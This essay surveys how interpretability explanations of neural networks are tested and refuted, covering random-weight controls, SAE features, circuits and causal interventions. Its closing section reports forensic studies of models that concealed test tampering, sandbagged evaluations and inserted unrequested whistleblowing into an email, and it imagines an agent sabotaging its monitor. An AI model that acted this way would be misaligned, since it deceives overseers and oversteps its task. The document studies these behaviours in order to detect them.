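In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from AI research. Saliency maps, probes, SAEs, circuit searches and causal abstraction have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

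Some of these results are more damaging than others. Méloux and colleagues found several perfect explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. These networks do compute the gate, so some account of how they do it must be true. A probe that detects sentiment in a network that has never learned any language is a clearer warning.

The paper proposes a control that would have caught many of these errors. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to $B$ copies with random weights, and count how often a copy scores at least as well:

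$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies scoring at least as well}}{B + 1}.$$

The smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, with 20 copies and about 0.01 with 100. A small value means that a random network of the same design would rarely give such a good result.

Three experiments, each with 100 randomised copies of the model, show how much the comparison matters. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did. In the third experiment, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. Using only the embeddings, the numbers that first represent each word, the probe already explained about 45% of the variation. When the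 researchers kept the embeddings and randomised only the layers after them, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the randomised ones.

A layer that does no better than random layers in this comparison may still contain the information. Words reveal a lot about their part of speech, and much of this information survives even random layers. The comparison tests whether training added anything, which is usually what a researcher wants to claim. Other controls test different claims, and some, such as shuffling the labels or rotating the activations at random, need little enough compute to run on large models.

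*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this control a low bar, since two rival explanations can both clear it. It therefore asks researchers to specify what questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they measure error. The error of an explanation $e$ is then

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\big].$$

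Here $q$ is a question drawn from the chosen set $\mu$, such as "what would the output be if this neuron were 0?". The network's actual answer is $q(\mathfrak{C})$, the explanation's answer is $S_e(q)$, and $D$ measures the difference between them. If $\mu$ consists of swaps and $D$ is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, then $1 - L_\mu$ is the IIA. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest error. If several do, the paper recommends reporting all of them, together with the statistical uncertainty, instead of only the one the researchers' program returned.

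### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

An economist who claims that a policy caused an effect must usually state the assumptions that justify the claim. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) looked for such statements in ten interpretability papers, which they chose to cover circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction and probes.

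None of the ten papers had a section on these assumptions. Six discussed them in part, and four did not state them. Five papers presented a good score on a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim, without saying what else had to be true. Three others presented it that way but added some caveats. The remaining two, both studies of how such methods fail, clearly separated the score from the assumptions.

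In a second audit, two people each classified the same 30 papers. They judged that between 19 and 26 relied on a score in this way, depending on how the audit settled their disagreements. Neither found a section on assumptions in any paper, but this is weak evidence because they read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal such a section. They also agreed on how well a paper disclosed its assumptions in only 57% of cases. The first audit is more informative on this point because it included searches of the main texts, but one person did all the coding and the sample was small and not random.

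Lin and Liu want researchers to state whether a claim is causal, name the method that justifies it, list its assumptions, test or stress at least one, and explain what would change if an assumption failed. For the indirect-object circuit, they list three assumptions: the circuit includes every pathway that matters, patching doesn't activate pathways that are normally dormant, and the logit difference measures the right thing. Wang and colleagues had already tested the first with their completeness criterion and reported large gaps, so a list would have made that weakness easier to notice without adding evidence.

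Joshi and colleagues offer more specific guidance by comparing what papers often claim with what their evidence supports. The last column of this table gives the additional evidence they suggest.

| Claim | What the usual evidence supports | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| This is the circuit for the behaviour | This circuit can produce the behaviour | Other pathways of a specified kind ruled out |
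| The model uses this concept | A probe can read the concept | Interventions on the concept |
| This part is necessary | Changing this part can change the output | Removal tests as well as restoration tests, and a statement of what stays fixed |
| These SAE features are the model's concepts | They are one sparse way to rebuild the activations | Data in which the concepts vary sufficiently |
| The model represents honesty along this direction | Adding the direction makes outputs more honest | The effect carries over to other kinds of prompt and is specific to honesty |

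The table can prevent overstatement, but it can't tell a researcher how to choose between two explanations that have both met their requirements.

### Adding interventions

One reply is that researchers should run more tests. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at or weighing them reveals no difference, but a magnet does.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that this works for the network with two sufficient units. Faithfulness alone can't distinguish between unit 1, unit 2 and the pair. Preferring smaller circuits rules out the pair but leaves the single units tied. No rule that treats the units alike can break this tie, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

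The next step is to set one unit at a time to 0 or 1 and derive each circuit's prediction. A circuit that leaves a unit out predicts that changing that unit has no effect.

| Intervention | Network's output | Circuit with unit 1 | Circuit with unit 2 | Circuit with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $x$ | $x$ | $x$ | $x$ |
| Set unit 1 to 0 | $x$ | 0 | $x$ | $x$ |
| Set unit 1 to 1 | 1 | 1 | $x$ | 1 |
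| Set unit 2 to 0 | $x$ | $x$ | 0 | $x$ |
| Set unit 2 to 1 | 1 | $x$ | 1 | 1 |

Each single-unit circuit now makes two wrong predictions, and only the circuit with both units is always right. More generally, adding questions can reduce the number of candidates with no wrong answers but can't increase it.

But the researchers had only four candidates and knew in advance which interventions would separate them. In a large network, a backup pathway may work on only some inputs, so nobody knows beforehand which interventions will reveal it. The XOR results also show that swaps alone are not enough, since all 159 placements had passed every swap. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter requirement from the theory of causal abstraction: an explanation should account for all of the network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving any part out.

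### Choosing among the survivors by their virtues

Several theories often fit the data, and scientists prefer the one that is simpler or explains more. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply this idea to neural networks. They first require that an explanation be about the network itself, refer to real parts of it, give a step-by-step causal account, and make testable predictions. They then compare the qualifying explanations by their virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

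They draw these virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science.

| Tradition | What makes an explanation good |
|---|---|
| Bayesian | It makes the observed data probable, commits itself to narrow predictions, and was plausible beforehand |
| Thomas Kuhn | It is accurate, consistent, simple and broad, and it leads to successful new predictions |
| David Deutsch | It is testable, as Karl Popper required, and hard to vary |
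| Nomological | It appeals to general laws |

The Bayesian virtues include co-explanation, which measures how much better an explanation accounts for observations together than one at a time:

$$\text{CoEx}(E) = \log \frac{P(x_1, \ldots, x_n \mid E)}{P(x_1 \mid E) \cdots P(x_n \mid E)}.$$

Suppose a coin lands heads twice, and the explanation is that it has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Under this explanation, each result has a probability of 1/2, and so do the two together, whereas two independent fair tosses would both land heads with a probability of 1/4. The explanation gains $\log_2 2$, or 1 bit, because it connects the tosses. An induction head that helps with many tasks could similarly connect several of a network's behaviours.

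An explanation is hard to vary if small changes make it worse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express this as a local maximum of

$$hv(E) = \log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E),$$

where $\text{Acc}(E)$ is the probability of the data according to the explanation and $k(E)$ is the explanation's complexity. For example, suppose a model always matches the verb to the subject on 100 prompts. One explanation says this, and a rival says that the model matches the last noun, which is wrong on ten prompts. Each gives a 99% probability to the verb it predicts. With made-up complexities in bits, the scores are as follows.

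| Explanation | Log probability of the data | Complexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the subject | −1.5 | 20 | −21.5 |
| Match the subject, with an added exception | At best 0 | 30 | At best −30 |
| Match the last noun | −67.7 | 15 | −82.7 |
| Match the last noun, with an exception for the ten errors | −1.5 | 25 | −26.5 |

Adding an exception to the first explanation makes it worse, because the extra complexity outweighs any possible gain in accuracy. Adding one to the second greatly improves it, so the second was easy to vary. But if no small edit improves the patched version, it is a local maximum and therefore hard to vary too. An explanation can thus be hard to vary without being the best one, and comparing the scores requires an agreed measure of complexity.

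Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the virtues to rate four methods:

| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering, which treats each input like a typical member of its group | Testable, and as simple as the researcher chooses | Gives no causal account and may handle unusual inputs badly |
| SAEs | Testable, and judged on accuracy and simplicity | Easy to vary, since some features hardly affect the output and researchers can keep adding more |
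| Circuits | Testable, and accurate under interventions | Seldom connect different behaviours or appeal to general laws |
| Compact proofs | Reward both accuracy and simplicity | Nobody knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models |

These ratings are judgements about methods, so they don't settle which of two circuits is correct, though the choice of virtue sometimes can. Researchers usually measure the simplicity of an SAE's explanation by how few features are active. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, measuring it by the length of the whole description instead made the explanation unique and gave a principled way to choose the number of features. A unique explanation may still not match what the network uses, and they leave open how to ensure that the chosen features affect the model's behaviour.

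They need the virtues to point towards truth because they believe there is something definite to discover. In their view, a network that learns to generalise develops representations and mechanisms that already amount to an implicit explanation of its behaviour, and a good explanation uncovers them. If so, two conflicting accounts of that structure can't both be right.

The toy network shows why this doesn't guarantee a single answer. It has one definite structure, but "unit 1 is enough" and "unit 2 is enough" are both true of it. The two statements are equally simple and equally accurate, so the virtues give no reason to rank one above the other. They conflict only when someone takes either to mean "this unit is the mechanism". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that a network may implement one particular algorithm, but points out that a researcher who wants to recover it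 still needs evidence that singles it out.

### Accepting several explanations

A third reply is that uniqueness doesn't matter if an explanation lets people predict or control the model. This view came up in a dispute about DAS that Méloux and colleagues describe. Critics had argued that swapping activations along a learned direction can activate a dormant pathway, producing an explanation that misrepresents how the network normally works. Defenders replied, among other things, that the explanation still allowed researchers to predict and manipulate the model. There is also a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

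The precedent applies only if the surviving explanations agree on everything someone wants to know. In the toy network, knowing about either unit is enough to predict the intact network's outputs, but an engineer who wants to stop the behaviour has to know about both.

How much ambiguity is acceptable depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that to sort inputs into two classes, researchers can use a representation that mixes its features linearly, as long as a straight boundary still separates the classes. Steering a model requires finding the right group of directions for a concept, but not each direction separately. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires isolating the individual feature.

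Explanations that agree on every tested input may diverge on new ones. Joshi and colleagues interpret the failure of SAE probes on unfamiliar data as an example of this, in which the training data had not determined which features would carry over. Someone who accepts several explanations for the sake of prediction therefore still has to find inputs on which the explanations predict different behaviour, and test the model on them.

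## Whether an explanation holds when more of the network is examined

Even an explanation with no known rival can fail when researchers test inputs, parts of the network or replacements that the original tests left out. Most explanations of neural networks are based on one kind of prompt and a small part of the network, so much usually remains untested. Further tests may refine the original claims or refute them.

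### New inputs

To find out what the neurons in BERT's last layer stand for, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked up the sentences that activate each neuron most strongly. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, it responded most to sentences that began with a date and reported an event. Among sentences from novels, it responded most to those in which a character took something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

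Two people looked for a pattern in each set of ten top-activating sentences. Both found one in 80% of the sets for neurons, but in only 14% of sets of random sentences, so they were not simply imagining the patterns. However, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Random directions also looked as meaningful as neurons, with a pattern in 82% of their sets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of this to the way BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences that lie furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and so resemble each other, even if the direction doesn't represent any concept.

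Among these Quora questions, neuron 221 still responds most strongly to those about songs, but it does not stand for the meaning of songs. Some broader claims held in all four datasets. For 1.9% of the neuron-word pairs tested, the word became steadily more or less common in every dataset as the neuron's activation rose. Chance alone would produce such a trend in about 1.7% of pairs in one dataset, and far less often in all four.

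Bolukbasi and colleagues advise researchers to use several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) follows this advice by using prompts from at least two parts of a mixed collection, but concedes that researchers could still misinterpret a neuron if its activation peaked only in one kind of text.

The indirect-object circuit has had a similar test. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. This algorithm cannot select a name if both are repeated. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit on such sentences, in which the correct name appears two or three times.

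| Mentions of the right name | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (original sentences) | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

GPT-2 small still preferred the right name about 89% of the time when both names occurred twice. The circuit did even better, although its algorithm should have failed on these sentences. Nainani and colleagues traced this result to the way the circuit was tested. Only the wrong name was repeated in the original sentences, so the published circuit lets the duplicate-token heads receive information only from that name's second mention. The test replaces everything else with averages, which removes the repetition of the right name that made the new sentences difficult.

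They then searched for a circuit on the new sentences and found the same 26 heads, with 10 or 20 extra connections that carry information about the right name's repetitions. The enlarged circuits reached a little under 80% of the model's logit difference. This result refines the claim that these heads produce the answer. However, the model usually chooses correctly when both names are repeated, which refutes the algorithm as a general account. The order of the names seems to matter, since one previous-token head mostly attends to whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is the right one.

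*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that all the parts of the circuit also appear in the larger GPT-2 medium. Part of the circuit copies an item from a list of options, whether or not the item is an indirect object, so the original description was too narrow. Circuits do not always carry over to new prompts, however. For verb agreement, some rewordings led to circuits that shared almost no connections, and *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) warns against assuming that a circuit will either be reused or fail in a new setting.

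### Finer detail

Researchers choose the size of the dictionary from which an SAE draws its features. In a larger dictionary, separate features for algebra and geometry may replace a single "maths" feature. Researchers call this feature splitting. As long as one of the new features is active whenever the old one was, the split refines the claim that the activation represents maths.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a less harmless version in the language model Gemma 2 2B. A feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" was active on most words beginning with S but inactive on "short", which the model can spell. A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and removing it greatly weakened the model's preference for the letter S. The "short" feature contained a component along the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers removed that component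 first, removing the rest of the feature no longer had a significant effect.

SAE training rewards this arrangement because training favours using few features at a time. To represent the word "short", the SAE could activate both its "starts with S" feature and its "short" feature. It can get the same result with the "short" feature alone by adding the S direction to it. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption and found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives both splitting and absorption from the conditions for an optimal SAE, so better training towards the same goal would not remove them.

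The claim that the feature is active whenever a word starts with S is false, because absorption leaves it inactive on some of those words. A researcher who looked only at the words that activate the feature would not find these exceptions. If a feature for deceptive behaviour had the same gap, a monitor that relied on it could miss some of the cases it was meant to catch.

Splitting can also make an explanation harder to understand. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an SAE that spread a yes-or-no fact about word position in the indirect-object task over at least ten features. Each feature was active on a small set of prompts with no apparent meaning.

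If splitting eventually stopped, researchers might hope to reach a final list of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls such a list canonical if it is unique, complete, and made of features that cannot be divided further. The paper compares SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 features.

One study tested the completeness of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by inserting features from a larger SAE into it. If the smaller SAE then reconstructed the activations more accurately, it had been missing information. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, and adding such features tended to improve the reconstruction. One such feature responded to the phrase "make sure".

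To test whether features can be divided, researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the directions of 49,152 features from a large one. It described each direction using about four simpler features on average. "Einstein", for example, became a combination that included scientists, famous people, astronomy and German. Training favours using few active features at a time, which can lead a large SAE to learn such combinations. Six features are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, but a blue square then activates two of them. With nine features, one for each combination, it activates only one.

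The second SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so it left much of each feature undivided. The network might also use a direction as a single unit even if it can be written as a sum. The evidence against completeness is therefore stronger than the evidence against indivisibility. Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose an SAE's size to suit the task, though they studied only two models and no very large SAEs.

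Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They assume that activations are sums of a few indivisible features, and prove that under suitable conditions larger SAEs recover more of these, starting with the most common. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. Some broad features disappeared in larger SAEs and returned in even larger ones, as the theory predicts.

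These results conflict less than the two titles suggest, because a dictionary can have a stable core and still be incomplete. At 70% persistence, many features have no lasting match. Peng and colleagues also stress that the researcher must choose the right degree of sparsity, and a poor choice may explain some of the earlier splitting. In a toy task from *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), the number of features levelled off when the pressure towards sparsity was strong enough but kept growing when it was weak.

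Another option is to divide the network's weights instead of its activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a method of this kind that used between 6,500 and 7,000 components however many it was allowed, whereas the number of features from two activation-based methods grew with the size of the dictionary. Because the number of components is stable, an explanation built from them is less likely to change when a researcher allows more, though this doesn't prove that the components are the right ones.

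Until researchers settle this, anyone who names an SAE feature in an explanation should state whether the claim depends on the particular SAE used. One way to check is to retrain the SAE and see whether the feature recurs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares 21 SAEs for each layer of GPT-2 and reports that features that recur across them are more common in later layers.

### Parts left out

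When researchers remove one part of a network, another part may compensate, which is called self-repair. The backup heads in the indirect-object circuit do this. Suppose a head adds 4 points to the right name's lead over the wrong one, and a backup head adds 3 points only when the first is removed. Removing the first head then lowers the lead by 1 point, not 4, so a head's contribution in ordinary runs can differ from the effect of removing it.

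Self-repair can happen without a backup. The circuit's two negative name movers looked strange in 2022 because they lower the right answer's score. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied one of them across ordinary text. If earlier layers predict a word that has appeared in the text, the head lowers that word's score, which limits overconfident copying. They estimated that this mechanism explains about 77% of the head's effect.

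Suppose a copying head adds 4 points and the suppressing head takes 2 of them away. If we remove the copying head, the suppressing head has nothing to suppress, so the lead falls by 2 points instead of 4. It is still true that negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, as originally described. The later work refined this description by showing that the head does the same to other words, and why that helps the model. It would refute the claim that the head's job was to interfere with the indirect-object task.

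Other omitted heads matter because they contribute to the model's mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) generated 100,000 indirect-object prompts and found 884 on which GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one. With the omitted heads replaced by averages, the published circuit matched the model's answer on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but on only 15.2% of its errors. On most of the remaining errors, the circuit gave the right answer. Errors make up less than 1% of the prompts, so they barely affect an average over all prompts.

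Zhang and colleagues then searched for omitted heads that would restore the errors, and added 63 combinations of head and token position to the circuit. On 26,000 new prompts, this extension raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of a similar kind raised agreement on errors to at most 41%. Shifting the circuit's scores towards the wrong name, by enough to cause the same loss on correct answers, raised it to 20%.

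Some of the added heads carry information about the object in the sentence, which the original algorithm does not include. Zhang and colleagues replaced that information with what the heads would have received if the object had been a snack instead of, for example, a bone. This restored the right name in 107 of the 137 errors that the extension had newly reproduced. When they held the subject-inhibition heads at their earlier outputs, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. Much of the object's influence therefore passes through heads that were already in the published circuit.

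The claim that the 26 heads can select the right name still stands, but they do not account for the model's choice on every prompt. The extension may also need revision, because it still misses a quarter of the errors and Zhang and colleagues traced the causes for only one circuit.

Some methods record what they leave out. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the model's answer on a single prompt. To build a graph, they replace the model's MLPs with a trained set of features and add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activations. These terms make the totals correct, but the graph does not explain where the errors come from. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter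 of the prompts they tried.

A claim that one chain of features contributed to the answer might still hold after researchers explain the error term. They are more likely to have to revise a claim that this chain was the main cause, because a large error term could contain a stronger cause or one that cancels the chain's effect. Published case studies also come mostly from prompts where the method worked, so they are a poor guide to how often it will work on a new prompt.

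### An opponent who chooses the replacements

A critic can also challenge an explanation by proposing a rival and working out which replacements would distinguish the two. A false hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing if the random replacements help on some inputs and hurt on others. Chan and colleagues suggested using an opponent to catch such cases.

Consider a network that receives two random bits and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1, but actually just outputs the first bit. A researcher claims that it outputs the second bit, so the first bit can be replaced with the first bit of any other input. The opponent allows this replacement only when the second bit is 1.

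| Input | Right answer | Error rate of the network | After random replacement | With the opponent's restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Average | – | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Random replacement leaves the average unchanged, so the false claim passes the test. If the claim were true, the opponent's restriction would also make no difference, but it halves the error rate. Comparing the errors input by input would also have exposed the problem.

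Restricting which replacements are allowed does not always expose a false explanation. Suppose a unit copies a bit, which is 0 or 1 equally often, to the output. The behaviour to be explained is that the output averages 0.5, and a researcher claims that the bit is irrelevant to this average. If we replace each bit with one from a random input, the average is still 0.5. An opponent who divides the inputs into groups and allows replacements only within each group gets the same result, because random draws within the groups leave the overall share of 1s unchanged. But an opponent who can choose each replacement will insert 1 every time, which raises the average to 1.

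The result refutes the claim that the bit's value is irrelevant. It does not refute the narrower claim that it doesn't matter which input the bit came from, provided the draw is random. The researcher might object that an endless series of 1s never occurs in the data. But there is a better explanation, namely that

$$\text{average output} = P(b = 1),$$

which predicts 0.5 for the original data, 1 for the opponent's replacements, and the right average for any other mixture. The researcher who called the bit irrelevant has no comparable account of why the average moved.

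Choosing the worst replacement makes the test stricter but less informative. A nearly correct hypothesis can fail because of one harmful replacement among millions, so the worst case alone shows little about how wrong a hypothesis is. The opponent's explanation may also divide the network in a way that nobody can combine with the original explanation. The researchers who developed causal scrubbing suspect that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation, so a hypothesis that passes one opponent's test may still fail a cleverer opponent's.

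### Tests that create the effect they measure

An opponent who is allowed to insert any activations could insert ones that the network never produces. If the explanation then fails, the failure might be due more to the unnatural replacement than to a flaw in the explanation. An unnatural replacement can also make a false explanation look right.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a simple example. A network receives a number $x$ and has three hidden units, with $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = x$. Its output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which always equals $x$. Unit 1 is not connected to the output, and unit 2 is connected but always 0, so the output comes entirely from unit 3. We now take a run with $x = 0$ and copy in activations from a run with $x = 1$.

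| What we swap | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the part along the direction (1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The last swap gives exactly the output we would expect if the direction (1, 1, 0) carried $x$ to the output. The value along that direction does vary, but only because of unit 1, which has no effect. The swap moves half of the change into unit 2 and activates a dormant pathway. DAS chooses directions by their effect on the output, so it could choose this one. Makelov and colleagues reported similar cases in language models, including one for the indirect-object task.

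Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that that paper's definition of an illusion was too broad, because it also covers explanations that most people would find intuitive and desirable. They attributed the cases in language models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. Their objection matters because real networks often spread a value over many neurons, so a direction is not suspect just because it combines several of them.

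In the toy network, however, other tests show that the network does not normally use the direction, although the direction can control the output. Unit 2 is 0 in every ordinary run, swapping units 1 and 2 completely has no effect, and fixing unit 3 stops the output from following $x$.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) extended the concern to interventions in general in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. They found that common methods often push activations outside their normal range. Some of these shifts are harmless because they don't affect what the later layers compute, while others activate hidden pathways and change the model's behaviour. They proposed a training objective that keeps the altered activations closer to natural ones.

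An abnormal activation is therefore a reason to check a result, but does not by itself refute it. The researcher can repeat the test with activations from real runs, or look for the supposed pathway in unaltered runs. The second check proved useful for the repeated-name sentences. Nainani and colleagues compared the heads' attention in the circuit with their attention in the intact model, and found that several heads favoured the wrong name's repetition only in the circuit.

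### What an explanation should survive

A reasonable standard is that an explanation's claims stay true within limits its author sets in advance. The author should state which behaviour and inputs the explanation covers, how detailed it is, and which replacements should leave the behaviour unchanged. Someone who then tries new inputs of the stated kind, restores a part of the network that the explanation omitted, or deliberately looks for counterexamples within those limits may add to the explanation but should not find its claims false.

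If researchers have to narrow a claim after further testing, the original claim counts as refuted. Otherwise they could save any explanation by limiting it to the prompts already tested. The narrower claim may still be valuable, but it needs new evidence if they chose its limits to exclude the failures.

A good new explanation should also show why the old one seemed to work. The work on copy suppression did this for the negative name movers, and the vector-set account did it for the two earlier explanations of the group-operation networks. Bolukbasi and colleagues did it for a refuted claim by showing why a neuron's top sentences resemble each other even when the neuron has no single meaning.

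Later revisions to an explanation should not all go in a direction its author could have predicted. Most of the circuits that Zhang and colleagues tested across several tasks reproduced the model's correct answers much better than its errors. Anyone who publishes a new circuit now has reason to expect the same difference, and should measure it or weaken the claim before a critic points it out.

No explanation can meet the stronger demand that it survive unchanged. An explanation is useful because it leaves things out, so later work can always add some of what it omits, and there are always more prompts to try. Only a complete copy of the network would never need additions, but it wouldn't explain anything. Vague claims, such as the hypothesis that every part matters, come close to meeting the demand because no one can refute them, but they don't explain how the network works either.

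## Whether tests can show what a model believed or wanted

Suppose a company finds that its coding agent has put a bug into the program that monitors the agent. The agent may have been trying to escape monitoring, or it may have misread the code, and the bug looks the same in both cases. If the agent misread the code, the company can clarify its instructions or train it better on that kind of task. If it was trying to escape monitoring, fixing the bug leaves that aim in place, and the company should look for other sabotage and consider withdrawing the agent.

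An agent that aims to escape monitoring should take other opportunities to do so, such as disabling a log it has no other reason to touch, whereas a confused agent should stop making the mistake once someone clears up the confusion. Researchers can test these predictions without settling whether a network has beliefs and aims in the sense that people do.

### Model forensics

Researchers call this kind of investigation model forensics. In the protocol from *Model Incrimination* (2026), investigators first read the model's chain of thought, without assuming it is honest, to form hypotheses about why the model acted as it did. They then test the hypotheses, mainly by changing the prompt or the files the model sees. They have no known true answer to check the result against, so they look for agreement between independent methods.

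In one case, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 took an easy maths test and found a note in which an earlier instance of itself wrote that it had made the questions easy so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. Asked on the test form whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 answered no in 46.9% of runs. In its chain of thought, R1 often wrote that it should act consistently with the earlier instance because they were the same model.

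When the researchers attributed the tampering to a whistleblowing developer instead, R1's rate of concealment fell to 7.4%, a much larger drop than in other models. They also regenerated any sentence about the earlier instance while R1 was reasoning, which lowered the rate from 46.9% to 33.0%. In a control where the earlier instance had tampered with the test for fun, R1 concealed it in only 1 of 86 runs, so R1 evidently understood that the question covered the note.

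Both methods indicate that the source of the note mattered, but the exact reason is unclear. Concealment also fell when the researchers deleted the note's closing line, "I hope you understand why I did this," so R1 may have been responding partly to that appeal.

### The funding email

A more complicated case involves Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that was asked to improve a company's fundraising email to investors. One of the company's files showed that its main client used the product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, Kimi added a warning about this to the email, and the researchers counted these warnings as whistleblowing.

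| Change to the files or prompt | Runs with whistleblowing |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Replace the surveillance with something harmless | 0% |
| Remove the ethical content | 35% |
| Remove the statement that the workflow is automated and seldom checked | 51% |
| State that investors face no risk | 54% |
| Add an assessment that the work is lawful | 56% |
| State that disclosure would probably ruin the company | 57% |
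| Remove several of the main factors together | About 3% |

Removing the ethical content reduced whistleblowing far more than removing any other single factor, but more than half of it remained. Whistleblowing nearly stopped only when the researchers removed several factors at once.

The country's effect was easy to miss. Moving the company's work from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate from 65% to 59%, which could be chance. With several other factors already removed, the same change lowered it from 18% to 13%. When the researchers also removed the hint that the email misrepresented the business, moving the work to Sweden lowered the rate from 19% to 3%. The country seems to matter mainly when Kimi has few other reasons to speak up, as with the redundant units in the toy network.

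The researchers also varied the recipient. Kimi disclosed the surveillance to the company's board in 88% of runs and to a prospective buyer in 56%, but to a reporter in only 29%, a regulator in 23% and landlords in 11%. A model that simply objected to the surveillance should have disclosed it to all of them at similar rates. The researchers concluded that Kimi was protecting people who might make a costly decision without knowing the facts.

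That conclusion fits the results from changing the recipient better than those in the table, where telling Kimi that investors faced no risk lowered the rate by only 11 points. Changing the recipient also changes the email's purpose, and a model writing to a landlord has less reason to discuss clients at all.

The ethical edit, which replaced the surveillance of people with the surveillance of vehicles, was also imperfect. When the researchers required Kimi to justify its changes to the email, it no longer cited human rights, but 26% of its justifications still mentioned ethics, down from 84% before the edit. The 35% in the table is therefore not the rate for a model with no ethical concerns.

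Kimi's account of its motives depended on how the researchers asked. Its justifications for whistleblowing included protecting investors every time and legal compliance 97% of the time, both more often than ethics. When the researchers asked it to rank its motives, it usually put human rights first, which fits the effects of the edits better.

### The dispute over sandbagging

Sandbagging means deliberately performing worse than one can. Researchers have used several versions of an experiment in which a model takes an arithmetic test and reads in a file that the developers won't deploy it, and will train it to forget arithmetic, if it scores above 50%. R1 sandbagged in 60.5% of runs and OpenAI's o3 in 31.6%.

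R1's chain of thought suggested that it did not know what the user wanted. According to the prompt, the purpose was to see whether the model could be deployed, but according to the file, a high score would prevent deployment. R1 sometimes concluded that the user wanted a low score.

The forensics researchers made two sets of edits to remove this confusion without telling the model to do its best. In the first, they deleted the sentence about deployment, lengthened the file, and marked the passage on consequences as for developers only. In the second, they moved the passage into a log of changes, with a note that the rule still applied but that the model was not supposed to see it. Sandbagging fell to as little as 4.2% in R1 and to zero in o3. They concluded that confusion explained nearly all of the sandbagging in both models.

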